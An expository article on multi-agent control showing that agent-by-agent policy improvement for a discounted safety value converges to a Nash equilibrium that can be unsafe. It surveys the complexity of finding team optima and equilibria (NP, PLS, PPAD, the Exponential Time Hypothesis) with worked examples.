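# Computational cost, global optimality and the limits of Nash equilibrium in multi-agent control

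## Joint policies, equilibrium and the safety value

In multi-agent control, several decision-makers, called agents, steer a system at once. Examples include robots sharing warehouse aisles, drones flying in formation and vehicles merging at a junction. When the agents cooperate, the designer wants the combination of behaviours that works best for the whole team, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Practical methods therefore usually improve one agent's behaviour at a time. They typically stop at a Nash equilibrium, a combination that no agent can improve by changing its behaviour alone, though several agents might improve it by changing together.

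Stopping early may reduce performance when agents share a task such as moving parcels, but when they share a safety requirement, it can lead to a collision that the team could have avoided. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) addresses the safety case using reinforcement learning, in which agents improve their behaviour by trial and error. Li and Azizan prove that an idealised version of their method, with finitely many states and actions, converges to a Nash equilibrium of a safety objective. Assessing this result requires some definitions from game theory and control theory.

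### Agents, policies and equilibria

A state x is a full description of the system at one moment. For two robots carrying a load across a room, it holds the positions and speeds of the robots and the load. Time runs in steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and at each step every agent i picks an action uᵢ. Together these make up the joint action:

u = (u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

The dynamics are a fixed rule f that turns the current state xₜ and the joint action uₜ into the next state, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ). In the standard textbook, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) call such a model a stochastic game, since in general chance may also affect the next state. Li and Azizan mostly analyze the case without chance, and the definitions below follow their approach.

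A policy tells one agent what to do in every state, uᵢ = πᵢ(x). A joint policy lists one policy for each agent:

π = (π₁, π₂, …, πₙ)

If nothing in the system is random, a joint policy and a starting state determine the system's future path. A shared objective J then assigns each joint policy π a single number, J(π), which all the agents try to maximize.

Now write π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except agent i. A best response is a policy that does as well as agent i can while the others stay as they are:

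J(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = max over πᵢ′ of J(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

A joint policy π is a Nash equilibrium if every agent already plays a best response:

J(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ J(π) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′

It is team-optimal if no joint policy at all does better:

J(π) = max over π′ of J(π′)

Team theory, the part of decision theory about groups with one common goal, calls a Nash equilibrium of a shared objective "person-by-person optimal". Every team-optimal joint policy is also person-by-person optimal, because if no change raises J, no change by a single agent does, but the converse is false. Albrecht and colleagues describe a coordination game in which two agents each choose A or B and both receive 10 if they match and 0 if they do not. Matching on A and matching on B are both equilibria. If the reward for matching on B is reduced from 10 to 1, matching on B is still an equilibrium, because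 an agent who switches to A alone lowers the reward to 0. The team then receives 9 less than it could, and neither agent can fix this by acting alone.

The test for an equilibrium suggested in the textbook also never changes two agents' policies at once. For each agent i in turn, it holds the other agents' policies fixed, computes the best policy for agent i, and checks whether that policy beats the present one. This reduces one multi-agent problem to n single-agent problems.

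### Why an average is not enough

Reinforcement learning has several ways of writing down a safety requirement. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven. One of the most popular charges a cost c at each step and caps the expected total, with a discount factor γ below 1 and a threshold ξ:

E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ ξ

Constraining the total cost is popular largely because the total cost has the same mathematical form as the total reward, so the same algorithms handle both. A stricter formulation requires the cost to stay below its threshold at every step with probability one. Li and Azizan adopt a requirement of this stricter kind.

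A policy can meet a cap on expected cost without being safe at every step. Suppose a collision costs 1 per step, an episode lasts ten steps, there is no discounting, and the cap is 1. One policy collides at all ten steps in one episode out of ten and never collides in the others. Another collides at exactly one step in every episode. Both have an expected cost of 1 and so meet the cap, though neither is safe at every step. They also differ in how dangerous they are, since 90% of episodes pass without a collision under the first policy and none do under the second.

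A designer can tighten the cap to 0.1, which keeps the chance of a collision at or below 10% because the probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations. But that cap also rules out the first policy because its collisions last ten steps, even though its chance of a collision is exactly 10%. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for humanoid and aerial robots in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*: a suitable cumulative cost can imply that the robot stays in its safe region throughout with a prescribed probability, but the two requirements are not equivalent.

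Discounting loosens the cap further. With γ = 0.9, a collision at step 44 counts for less than a hundredth of a collision now. This accounting makes sense for energy use or wear, where savings in one run can offset an excess in another, but nothing in a later run can make up for a collision.

### The safety value

A safety margin h(x) expresses a requirement that must hold at every step, and is negative exactly when state x violates that requirement. For example, h(x) could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a required clearance. If there are several requirements, h is the smallest of their margins.

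A useful safety score has to account for the whole path, because a system with a healthy margin now may be unable to stay safe. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres from a wall that it cannot steer around, its margin is still 10 metres, but a crash is already certain. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such states to the limits on a machine's inputs. Work on robot navigation, such as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), calls them inevitable collision states.

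The safety value does that. For a joint policy π and a discount factor g between 0 and 1, Li and Azizan define it as

V(x) = inf over t of gᵗ⁺¹ h(xₜ), with x₀ = x

Here "inf", the infimum, is the greatest number that no term falls below, which is the smallest term if there is one. Since g is positive, discounting shrinks a margin without changing its sign. V(x) is therefore non-negative exactly when the path never violates the requirement. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding fact in continuous time. A collision at step 44 makes the safety value only slightly negative, but a designer who checks the sign will still catch it.

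Computing an infimum over an endless path sounds hopeless. But the first term is g h(x), and the remaining terms are g times the terms of a path that starts one step later, at the next state x′. This gives a recursion:

V(x) = g min( h(x), V(x′) )

Discounting gives the recursion a single solution. Take a state whose margin is −1 forever, so that x′ = x. Without discounting, the recursion is V = min(−1, V), which −1, −5 and −100 all solve. With g = 0.9, it becomes V = 0.9 min(−1, V), whose only solution is −0.9. Applying the discounted recursion to two different guesses of V multiplies the largest gap between them by at most g. This property, called contraction, guarantees that repeated application leads from any first guess to the correct V. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues introduced discounting into this kind of problem for that reason in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation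 for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018), and pointed out that it opened the problem to reinforcement learning.

Discounting makes the safety value exactly 0 for any path that stays safe forever with bounded margins, whether the margin is 200 or 2, because the discounted margins approach zero. Akametalu and colleagues noted that discounting should make distant events matter less, but a positive margin becomes more likely to set the infimum as discounting shrinks it. They therefore subtract an upper bound L from the margin before discounting and add it back afterwards. This distinguishes paths with large margins from those with small ones, but the value's sign no longer reliably shows whether a path stays safe. With L = 3 and g = 0.9, a path with margin 3 for ten steps and −1 ever after scores 3 − 4 × 0.9¹⁰, about 1.6, although it ends in a violation.

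A third version, due to Fisac and colleagues, is the common one in the learning literature. It adds a term to the recursion:

V(x) = (1 − g) h(x) + g min( h(x), V(x′) )

*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets g in this formula as the probability that the episode continues for another step. As g approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted worst margin. Li and Azizan omit the extra term for simplicity and note that their method extends to such variants.

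The sign of V sorts the states. The safe set of a joint policy π contains the states from which π stays safe forever:

S(π) = { x : V(x) ≥ 0 under π }

Control theorists call it a controlled invariant set, because a path that starts inside never leaves. The largest safe set contains the states from which at least one joint policy stays safe forever:

S* = { x : V(x) ≥ 0 under some joint policy }

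*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses the older name, viability kernel. The doomed car has a positive margin and lies outside this set. To find the set, a designer can solve the recursion for the best attainable safety value V*:

V*(x) = g min( h(x), max over u of V*(f(x, u)) )

The maximum runs over joint actions, all agents' choices at once, and this is where the number of agents begins to hurt.

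### Two robots and an obstacle

Two robots carry a load towards an obstacle. The starting state has margin 1, and each robot turns left or right. If both turn left, the load passes clear of the obstacle and the margin is 2 forever. If both turn right, the load scrapes along it and the margin is −1 forever. If they turn opposite ways, the load goes straight into it and the margin is −3 forever. Later actions have no effect, so the value of a joint policy depends only on its choice in the starting state. With g = 0.9, the four choices give the following results.

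| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Margins along the path | Discounted margins | Safety value of the starting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 1, 2, 2, 2, … | 0.9, 1.62, 1.458, 1.312, … falling towards 0 | 0 |
| right | right | 1, −1, −1, −1, … | 0.9, −0.81, −0.729, −0.656, … | −0.81 |
| left | right | 1, −3, −3, −3, … | 0.9, −2.43, −2.187, −1.968, … | −2.43 |
| right | left | 1, −3, −3, −3, … | 0.9, −2.43, −2.187, −1.968, … | −2.43 |

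The recursion gives the same values. For two right turns, the state after the turn has the value −0.9 found above, so the starting state has the value 0.9 min(1, −0.9) = −0.81.

Suppose the robots' shared objective is the safety value of the starting state, which is 0 under "both left" and −0.81 under "both right". In either case, a robot that switches alone lowers the value to −2.43. Both joint policies are therefore Nash equilibria, but only "both left" is team-optimal.

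These results do not depend on how the discount enters. Fisac and colleagues' version gives the starting state a value of 1 for two left turns, −0.8 for two right turns and −2.6 for opposite turns, and the two equilibria are the same. The example requires only that making the wrong turn together be unsafe and that opposite turns be worse. This will often be true when two machines carry a load between them.

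The starting state is in the safe set of "both left", and so in the largest safe set, but it is not in the safe set of "both right". A team at this second equilibrium will eventually violate the safety constraint even though a safe joint choice exists, and a procedure that changes one robot at a time will leave it there. Knowing that a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium therefore does not tell a designer whether it will keep the team safe, even from a state where another joint policy would.

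## The cost of finding the joint optimum, and of finding any equilibrium

For two robots that each turn left or right, a designer can find the safe choice by trying all four joint actions. Larger teams make this impractical. Suppose that n agents have C actions each, and that the designer has already computed the safety value V of their current joint policy. The direct way to improve the policy in a state x is to compare all joint actions by the states they lead to:

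max over u of g min( h(x), V(f(x, u)) )

Finding the joint optimum by comparing every combination of actions takes Cⁿ comparisons per state for n agents with C actions each. If the agents instead choose one after another, each taking the others' latest choices as given, each agent compares only its own C actions, so one round takes nC comparisons. With ten agents and five actions each, the joint search takes 9,765,625 comparisons and a round of the agent-by-agent search takes 50. With twenty agents, they take about 95 trillion and 100. At a million comparisons per second, the joint search for twenty agents would take about three years for a single state, and a round of the agent-by-agent search would take a ten-thousandth of a second.

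Li and Azizan adapted the step that takes less computation from earlier methods for maximizing rewards. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes one of these and calls it "far more economical" than the standard step. The same two orders of growth appear in *Multiagent Rollout and Policy Iteration for POMDP* (2020), which considers teams of repair robots that cannot observe the whole state and must plan from their beliefs about it.

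### What the smaller count leaves out

Both counts are for one state, but the method has to improve the policy in every state, and the number of states often grows exponentially with the number of agents too. If ten robots share a floor of 100 cells and the state records each robot's cell, there are up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, states, so even fifty comparisons per state is far too many.

Between improvements, the method must also compute the safety value of the new joint policy. Li and Azizan say that this requires no search over actions and that the computation typically grows only linearly with the number of agents. That is right if the states stay the same as the team grows, as when more heaters control the temperature of one room, but too optimistic if every new agent adds its own position and speed to the state. Their practical algorithm uses neural networks in place of a table of states,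 but their convergence theorem covers only the version with a table.

The counts also leave out the number of rounds. Each round changes the safety value, so the agents have to choose again. The theorem guarantees convergence but does not establish how quickly it happens. The value never falls and the number of joint policies is finite, so improvement must eventually stop, but that number is enormous.

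### Finding the team optimum

Whether any method can be faster than trying every joint action depends on how the designer describes the shared objective. If the description is a table with one entry per joint action, a single pass through its Cⁿ entries finds the largest, and no method could do much better. Designers usually have a much shorter description, such as a formula that computes J from the agents' choices, and would like a method that runs in polynomial time, meaning time that is at most a fixed power of the description's length.

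Any method that finds the team optimum can also solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a logical formula. The formula has m clauses, each with three alternatives, such as "A or B or not C", and the assignment must satisfy every clause. Let each variable be an agent that chooses true or false, and let the team's objective J be the number of satisfied clauses. The best attainable J is m exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

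NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in NP translates into 3-SAT, which makes finding the team optimum NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems, though nobody has proved it. Whether or not they are right, a designer who has only a simulator that returns J for one joint action at a time must try every joint action to be sure of finding the best, because the last untried one could be better than all the others.

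So far every agent has seen the full state. The problem is harder for teams whose members see different things. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2014) describe a simple case, called a two-prover game, in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^{o(log n)}-time breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis*. A referee draws a pair of questions and gives one to Alice and the other to Bob. The two can agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot talk during the game. They win or lose together, according to a known rule that depends on both questions and both answers.

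If Alice and Bob could see both questions, they could look up the best pair of answers in a table. Because Alice sees only her own question, her answer has to work with every question Bob might have received. Finding the best strategies is then NP-hard even given the complete table, and so is approximating the best chance of winning to within some fixed error.

A decentralised POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) extends this to many steps, with each agent acting on its own history of observations. Planning over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even with two agents. This means it is among the hardest problems in NEXP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. Li and Azizan avoid this difficulty by letting every agent's policy depend on the full state.

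### Finding an equilibrium of a shared objective

An equilibrium is easier to find than an optimum. Suppose the agents in the 3-SAT team start from any assignment and switch one at a time, each only when its switch satisfies more clauses. Each switch raises J by at least 1, and J cannot exceed m, so the team reaches an equilibrium after at most m switches. The equilibrium may leave some clauses unsatisfied even when another assignment would satisfy them all.

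This argument fails if the clauses have different weights, because a switch may then raise J by only a tiny fraction of the total. Finding an equilibrium is then a problem in the class PLS (polynomial local search). PLS contains the problems of finding a solution that no neighbouring solution beats, provided that a computer can check for a better neighbour in polynomial time. Here the solutions are joint actions, and neighbours differ in one agent's choice. An equilibrium always exists, since the improvements must eventually end. But finding one for the weighted 3-SAT team is PLS-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in PLS, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it.

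Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, use a construction that shows how long a chain of improvements can be. Each agent chooses 0 or 1. The payoff rises by 1 at each step along a path of joint actions, and everything off the path pays 0. The path changes one agent's choice at a time and never comes back next to a joint action it has already left, so there are no shortcuts. With three agents, one such path is

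000 → 001 → 011 → 111 → 110

with payoffs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. At each point before the end, exactly one agent can improve matters alone, and only by moving to the next point.

The longest such paths have 4 steps for three agents, 7 for four, 13 for five and 26 for six. For n agents, there is always a path of length at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. A team that starts at the beginning of the path and changes one agent at a time has to follow all of it. A round in which every agent chooses once takes 2n comparisons and advances the team by at most n steps, so the total work is of the same order as trying all 2ⁿ joint actions, even though each step takes less computation.

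The same thing can happen with a safety objective. Suppose the robots' first joint action fixes the margin forever after. Let the margin be 0 at the end of the path, −1 one step before it, −2 two steps before it and so on, with a still lower margin for everything off the path. The safety value of the starting state then ranks the joint actions as the payoffs did. Only the last is safe, and Li and Azizan's method may need exponentially many rounds to find it. (The state has to record the first joint action, so the number of states is exponential as well.)

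A designer can shorten the process by accepting a change only if it raises J by at least some tolerance ε. If J lies between 0 and 1, there can be at most 1/ε such changes, or 100 for a tolerance of 0.01. The team then stops at an ε-equilibrium, where no agent can gain ε or more by changing alone. But if the payoffs along a long path are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, each change raises J by less than 0.01, so the team stops where it started and misses almost all the value that further single changes would have brought.

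### Learning rules with long memories

Many learning rules are slower still because agents respond to the whole history of play. The oldest is fictitious play, in which each agent plays a best response to the average of the other's past actions. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, study it in games where two agents receive the same payoff. (These are the simplest potential games, in which one function records every agent's gain from changing alone.) This is their example with six actions each:

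| Agent 1's action | Agent 2 plays 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents start in the bottom left corner with a payoff of 1. If they take turns playing best responses to each other's latest action, they spiral inwards through payoffs of 2, 3, 4 and so on, and reach the maximum of 11 after ten changes of action. Under fictitious play they follow the same spiral but first reach 11 in round 2,552,449, even if they break every tie in favour of moving on.

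The delay arises because each agent responds to all of the other's past actions. When the agents first earn 4, agent 2 is playing action 6, which would have earned a total of 15 against agent 1's earlier actions, while action 2 would have earned nothing. From then on action 6 adds 4 per round and action 2 adds 5, so action 2 needs 15 rounds to catch up. The next two waits, at payoffs of 5 and 6, last 76 and 455 rounds. Panageas and colleagues prove that when each agent has C actions, the number of rounds grows at least as fast as 4^C × ((C/2 − 2)!)⁴. At C = 20 this expression is about 3 × 10³⁰, while alternating best responses need 38 changes.

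Anagnostides and colleagues extend the result to a family of rules called "follow the regularized leader", in which agents play a mixture of actions and shift probability towards those that have done well. The number of rounds these rules take can be exponential in the number of actions, even if the agents take turns. Fictitious play on the path described earlier takes even longer. It needs at least as many rounds as the factorial of the path's length, and that number is doubly exponential in the number of agents.

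These are worst cases for particular learning rules. In the two-agent game, a designer who has the table can pick out the 11. Anagnostides and colleagues also note that gradient descent, which has no such memory, finds approximate equilibria of potential games in polynomial time if the required precision is moderate. A slow learning rule is therefore not evidence that the equilibrium is hard to find.

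### Equilibria of general games

When agents have different objectives, an improvement for one may be a loss for another, and changes made one at a time can cycle. A Nash equilibrium still exists if agents may randomize, but finding one is a different kind of problem, in the class PPAD. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) defines this class through a problem called EndOfALine.

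Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two players. PPAD contains the problems that can be translated in polynomial time into a problem called EndOfALine, which concerns a network whose nodes are all the strings of n bits. One circuit computes the successor of any node and another computes its predecessor. The all-zeros node has a successor but no predecessor, so a line starts there. The task is to find another node where a line starts or ends. One must exist, because a line that starts in a finite network has to end, but following it may take a number of steps exponential in n.

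Finding an equilibrium can remain hard even when some error is allowed. In *PURE-CIRCUIT*, Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022) consider games in which each of many players plays a separate two-player game with every other player, using the same action in all of them. In their approximate equilibrium, players use only actions whose payoffs are within ε of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. With two actions per player, finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every ε below 1/3, and a polynomial-time method exists for ε = 1/3.

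*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) shows that in some games, any learning rule must have long-run behaviour that is not a Nash equilibrium. This contradicts economists' frequent reply that players will eventually find an equilibrium, however hard it is to compute. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, object that the proof relies on a game with unusual coincidences among its payoffs and on a demanding definition of convergence. In games without such coincidences, some rules do always converge, such as one that picks an equilibrium and moves the players straight towards it.

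Using this rule requires knowing where the equilibrium is. A step of the rule reveals a line on which an equilibrium lies, and Biggar and colleagues prove that a computer can find an equilibrium on a given line in polynomial time. If the step could also be computed in polynomial time, then so could an equilibrium, and every problem in PPAD would have a polynomial-time method. They conjecture that the same implication holds for any rule that always converges, even one that takes exponentially many steps. The conjecture remains open, and they show that a common style of proof is unlikely to settle it.

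They do prove a related result about rules with a measure of progress, a number that moves in one direction until the players reach an equilibrium. The rule and the measure cannot both be easy to compute for all games unless PPAD equals CLS, the class of problems in both PPAD and PLS. A team with a shared objective already has such a measure, J. This is why changing one agent at a time is sensible for a team but unreliable for agents with conflicting aims.

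### The best equilibrium after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If some equilibria are poor, a designer would like to find the best one. With a shared objective, this is the team optimum. In a general game, it is the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, and finding it exactly is NP-hard. Braverman and colleagues examine the approximate version, with allowed error ε, for two players with N actions each. The best known method, due to Lipton, Markakis and Mehta, tries all mixtures of about (log N)/ε² actions, since such mixtures come close to any equilibrium. This takes time N^O(log N / ε²), which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential.

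Braverman and colleagues show that nobody can do much better by translating a 3-SAT formula with n variables into a two-player game. If the formula is satisfiable, the game has an equilibrium with an average payoff of 1. If not, the average payoff of every approximate equilibrium is below 1 by at least a fixed amount. The translation uses an intermediate two-prover game in which Alice and Bob each receive a batch of about √n questions. By the birthday paradox, batches of that size are likely to have a constraint in common. The final two-player game has size about 2^√n, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

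A polynomial-time method for finding the best approximate equilibrium would therefore solve 3-SAT in about 2^√n time. This would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT requires 2^(cn) time for some constant c above 0. Braverman and colleagues concluded that, if the hypothesis is true, the method of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta is essentially optimal.

In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026):

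(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate algorithm whose exponent also grows more slowly than n. The premise of the lower bound by Braverman and colleagues therefore no longer holds. This does not make the bound false, as Fortnow stresses of all such results, and it does not provide a faster way to find good equilibria.

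The translation does not depend on the hypothesis. A polynomial-time method for finding good equilibria would still solve 3-SAT in time of about 2^√n, far faster than the new algorithms. For a million variables, ignoring constant factors, the exponent would be about 1,000, or 20,000 with a logarithmic factor included, compared with about 970,000 in OpenAI's bound. The new algorithms also do not rule out a weaker hypothesis, that 3-SAT requires time 2^(n^(1−o(1))), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as the input grows. That hypothesis would restore most of the lower bound, because finding a good equilibrium would then require time N^((log N)^(1−o(1))).

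Rubinstein's lower bound for finding any approximate equilibrium of a two-player game rests on a different assumption, the "ETH for PPAD". This is the assumption that EndOfALine requires time 2^Ω̃(n), where n is now the size of the description of the two circuits and the tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors. EndOfALine reduces to 3-SAT with roughly n variables, so the new algorithm also improves the exponent for EndOfALine, but by less than a factor of log n. That improvement would refute a version of the assumption with a plain 2^(cn) bound, but it does not refute the version Rubinstein uses. If that version is true, finding approximate equilibria still requires time N^((log N)^(1−o(1))).

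None of this makes a controller run faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. A better version would still have to handle control problems, which involve numbers such as distances and speeds. Translating arithmetic into logical clauses adds many variables, and Fortnow notes that this is why the algorithm brings no improvement for problems such as the travelling salesman. Designers who have only a simulator cannot use the algorithm, because they have no formula to give it.

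## The agent-by-agent update and where it stops

An agent-by-agent update starts from an existing joint policy. The designer first evaluates this policy by working out how well the team will do from each state if it keeps following it. The agents then take turns, each picking the best action given the new choices of the agents before it and the old choices of the agents after it. Once every agent has chosen in every state, the designer evaluates the new joint policy and starts another round. The procedure stops when a whole round leaves the policy unchanged.

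### Rollout, one agent at a time

*Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2021) builds this update from rollout, a simpler method that improves a "base policy", often a rule of thumb, while the system is running. For each action available in the current state, a computer simulates the team taking that action and then following the base policy. It then picks the action with the lowest expected cost. (Bertsekas minimizes costs where Li and Azizan maximize a value, but the reasoning is the same.) The resulting policy never does worse than the base policy. With several agents, however, the computer must compare joint actions, and their number grows exponentially with the number of agents.

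Bertsekas avoids this search by describing the problem differently. Between the state x and the next state, he inserts artificial states in which only some of the agents have chosen:

x → (x, u₁) → (x, u₁, u₂) → … → next state

The artificial states take no time and add no cost, so the team can do exactly what it could do before, at the same cost, but only one agent chooses at each point. With ten agents and five actions each, this adds 2,441,405 artificial states for every real one. These extra states do not slow rollout down, because rollout does its calculations only in the states that the system passes through. In one time step, these are the real state and nine artificial ones, with five actions to compare in each.

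Bertsekas illustrates the method with two spiders hunting two stationary flies on a line. The base policy sends each spider towards the nearest fly, and to the right if the two flies are equally near. Suppose the flies are at 0 and 10 and the spiders at 6 and 8. Both spiders go right. After two steps, one catches the fly at 10 and the other has reached 8. The spider at 8 then needs eight more steps to catch the fly at 0, so the hunt takes ten steps in all.

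With rollout, the spider at 6 compares its two possible first moves. Moving right leads to the ten steps just described. Moving left takes it to 5, where the base policy would send it back to 6 while its partner catches one fly. It would then need six more steps to reach 0, for a total of eight, so it moves left. At 5 the same comparison favours left again, and the team catches both flies in six steps, the shortest possible time. The base policy doesn't coordinate the spiders, but with rollout they divide the work because each takes account of what the other will do later when choosing its own move.

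In a version with several spiders and one randomly moving fly on a grid, agent-by-agent rollout performed about as well as rollout over joint actions. Both did much better than the base policy, and the spiders tried to encircle the fly. Bertsekas notes that it is generally unclear which kind of rollout will do better.

The method requires every agent to know the current state and the choices of the agents before it. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* shows what can happen when agents don't know the earlier choices. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. The cost is 0 if they differ, 1 if both choose 0 and 2 if both choose 1. They start with both at 0. If they choose at the same time, each finds that switching to 1 would reduce the cost to 0. Both switch, and the cost rises to 2. In the next round both switch back to 0, and they can repeat this cycle forever. If they take turns,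 one agent switches, the other sees this and stays, and the cost falls to 0 in the first round.

Taking turns is slow when there are many agents, so the same paper suggests making only nearby agents wait for each other and letting distant groups choose in parallel. Bertsekas's later article adds the option of training a neural network in advance to predict the agents' choices. The agents can then choose in parallel, but the quality of the result depends on the predictions.

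Policy iteration repeats rollout, with each improved policy serving as the next base policy. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* proves that agent-by-agent policy iteration reaches a Nash equilibrium after finitely many rounds if there are finitely many states and actions. The proof still holds if each agent picks any action strictly better than its present one, even if it isn't the best.

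### The version for the safety value

Bertsekas's result concerns costs that add up over time, whereas the safety value depends on the worst moment of a path. Li and Azizan show that the same update works for it. Let V be the safety value of the current joint policy π, and give each joint action u in state x the score

q(x, u) = g min( h(x), V(f(x, u)) )

This is the safety value that the team would get by playing u once and following π from then on. Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

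1. Compute V by applying the recursion for the safety value until it settles.
2. Shuffle the agents into a random order.
3. In every state x, let the agents choose in that order. If the order is 1, 2, …, n, agent 1 picks the u₁ that maximizes q(x, (u₁, π₂(x), …, πₙ(x))). Agent 2 then picks the u₂ that maximizes q(x, (π₁′(x), u₂, π₃(x), …, πₙ(x))), where π₁′(x) is agent 1's new choice, and so on.
4. Replace π with the new joint policy π′.

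The agents use the old V throughout the round, although it goes out of date as soon as one of them changes its policy. The proof has to show that using the outdated V does no harm.

It begins with a single state. When an agent's turn comes, it can always keep its old action, so its choice cannot lower the score. Going through the agents in order gives

V(x) = q(x, π(x)) ≤ q(x, (π₁′(x), π₂(x), …, πₙ(x))) ≤ … ≤ q(x, π′(x))

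So playing the new joint action once and then returning to the old policy is at least as safe as following the old policy throughout.

The next step is to show that the team can follow the new policy all the way. Let x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on be the path that π′ produces. The inequality above holds in every state on this path. In x₀ it gives V(x₀) ≤ g min( h(x₀), V(x₁) ), and in x₁ it gives V(x₁) ≤ g min( h(x₁), V(x₂) ). Substituting the second of these into the first gives

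V(x₀) ≤ min( g h(x₀), g² h(x₁), g² V(x₂) )

Repeating the substitution shows that V(x₀) is at most gᵗ⁺¹ h(xₜ) for every t. V(x₀) is therefore at most their infimum, which is the safety value of π′, so the new joint policy is at least as safe as the old one from every starting state.

The safety values therefore never fall from one round to the next. They also cannot exceed V*, the best attainable safety value, so they converge. The policies eventually stop changing too, provided that agents change their actions only for strictly better ones. Each change then raises the safety value of some state, so the agents can never return to an earlier joint policy, and there are only finitely many joint policies.

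When a round changes nothing, every agent's action is already the best one given the actions of the others:

V(x) = max over uᵢ of g min( h(x), V(f(x, (uᵢ, π₋ᵢ(x)))) ) for every agent i

For any one agent, this is the recursion for the best safety value it can reach while the others keep their policies. Because of discounting, the recursion has only one solution, so V is that best value. No agent can improve on it alone, even by changing its actions in many states at once, so the team has reached a Nash equilibrium.

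This last step is also where the proof falls short of the team optimum. A team-optimal joint policy has to satisfy

V(x) = max over u of g min( h(x), V(f(x, u)) )

Here the maximum is over all joint actions. The proof gives n equations, each with a maximum over one agent's actions, and all n can hold when the joint equation does not. If the agents compared all joint actions in each round, the last step would produce the joint equation, and the method would converge to the team optimum. But the method was designed to avoid that exponential search. V* appears in the proof only as an upper bound on the safety values, and no step shows that they reach it.

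Li and Azizan extend the result to systems with randomness by scoring each action according to the worst possible next state, however unlikely. A one-in-a-billion gust of wind counts as much as a certain one. The theorem does not cover their neural-network version, in which agents take turns adjusting their networks slightly in the direction that raises an estimate of the safety value. Because the estimate may be wrong, an agent's update can make the team less safe.

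### How the start, the order and ties decide the result

The problem of the two robots carrying a load has two equilibria, "both left" with a safety value of 0 and "both right" with −0.81. Opposite turns give −2.43. If the algorithm starts at either equilibrium, it stops there after one round, so the result is safe when it starts at "both left" and unsafe when it starts at "both right".

If the robots start by turning opposite ways, the result depends on who chooses first:

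| Initial choices (robot 1, robot 2) | Result if robot 1 chooses first | Result if robot 2 chooses first |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | both left, 0 | both left, 0 |
| right, right | both right, −0.81 | both right, −0.81 |
| left, right | both right, −0.81 | both left, 0 |
| right, left | both left, 0 | both right, −0.81 |

The robot that chooses first switches to match its partner, which then has no reason to change. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* contains an example with the same pattern. Because Li and Azizan's algorithm shuffles the update order, two runs from the same initial policy can end differently, one safe and the other unsafe. Li and Azizan acknowledge that the outcome depends on the initial policy and the update order.

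Bertsekas suggests that designers try several update orders, or let the spiders nearest to a fly choose first. But no order helps a team that starts at "both right", because neither robot will switch first.

Bertsekas expects that base policies will rarely be equilibria in practice because they have to be simple. But simplicity may not prevent this, since "always turn right" is about as simple as a policy can be and is still an equilibrium. As with driving on the right, nobody gains by being the only one to do otherwise. Repeating the update also makes the problem more likely, since policy iteration continues until it reaches an equilibrium.

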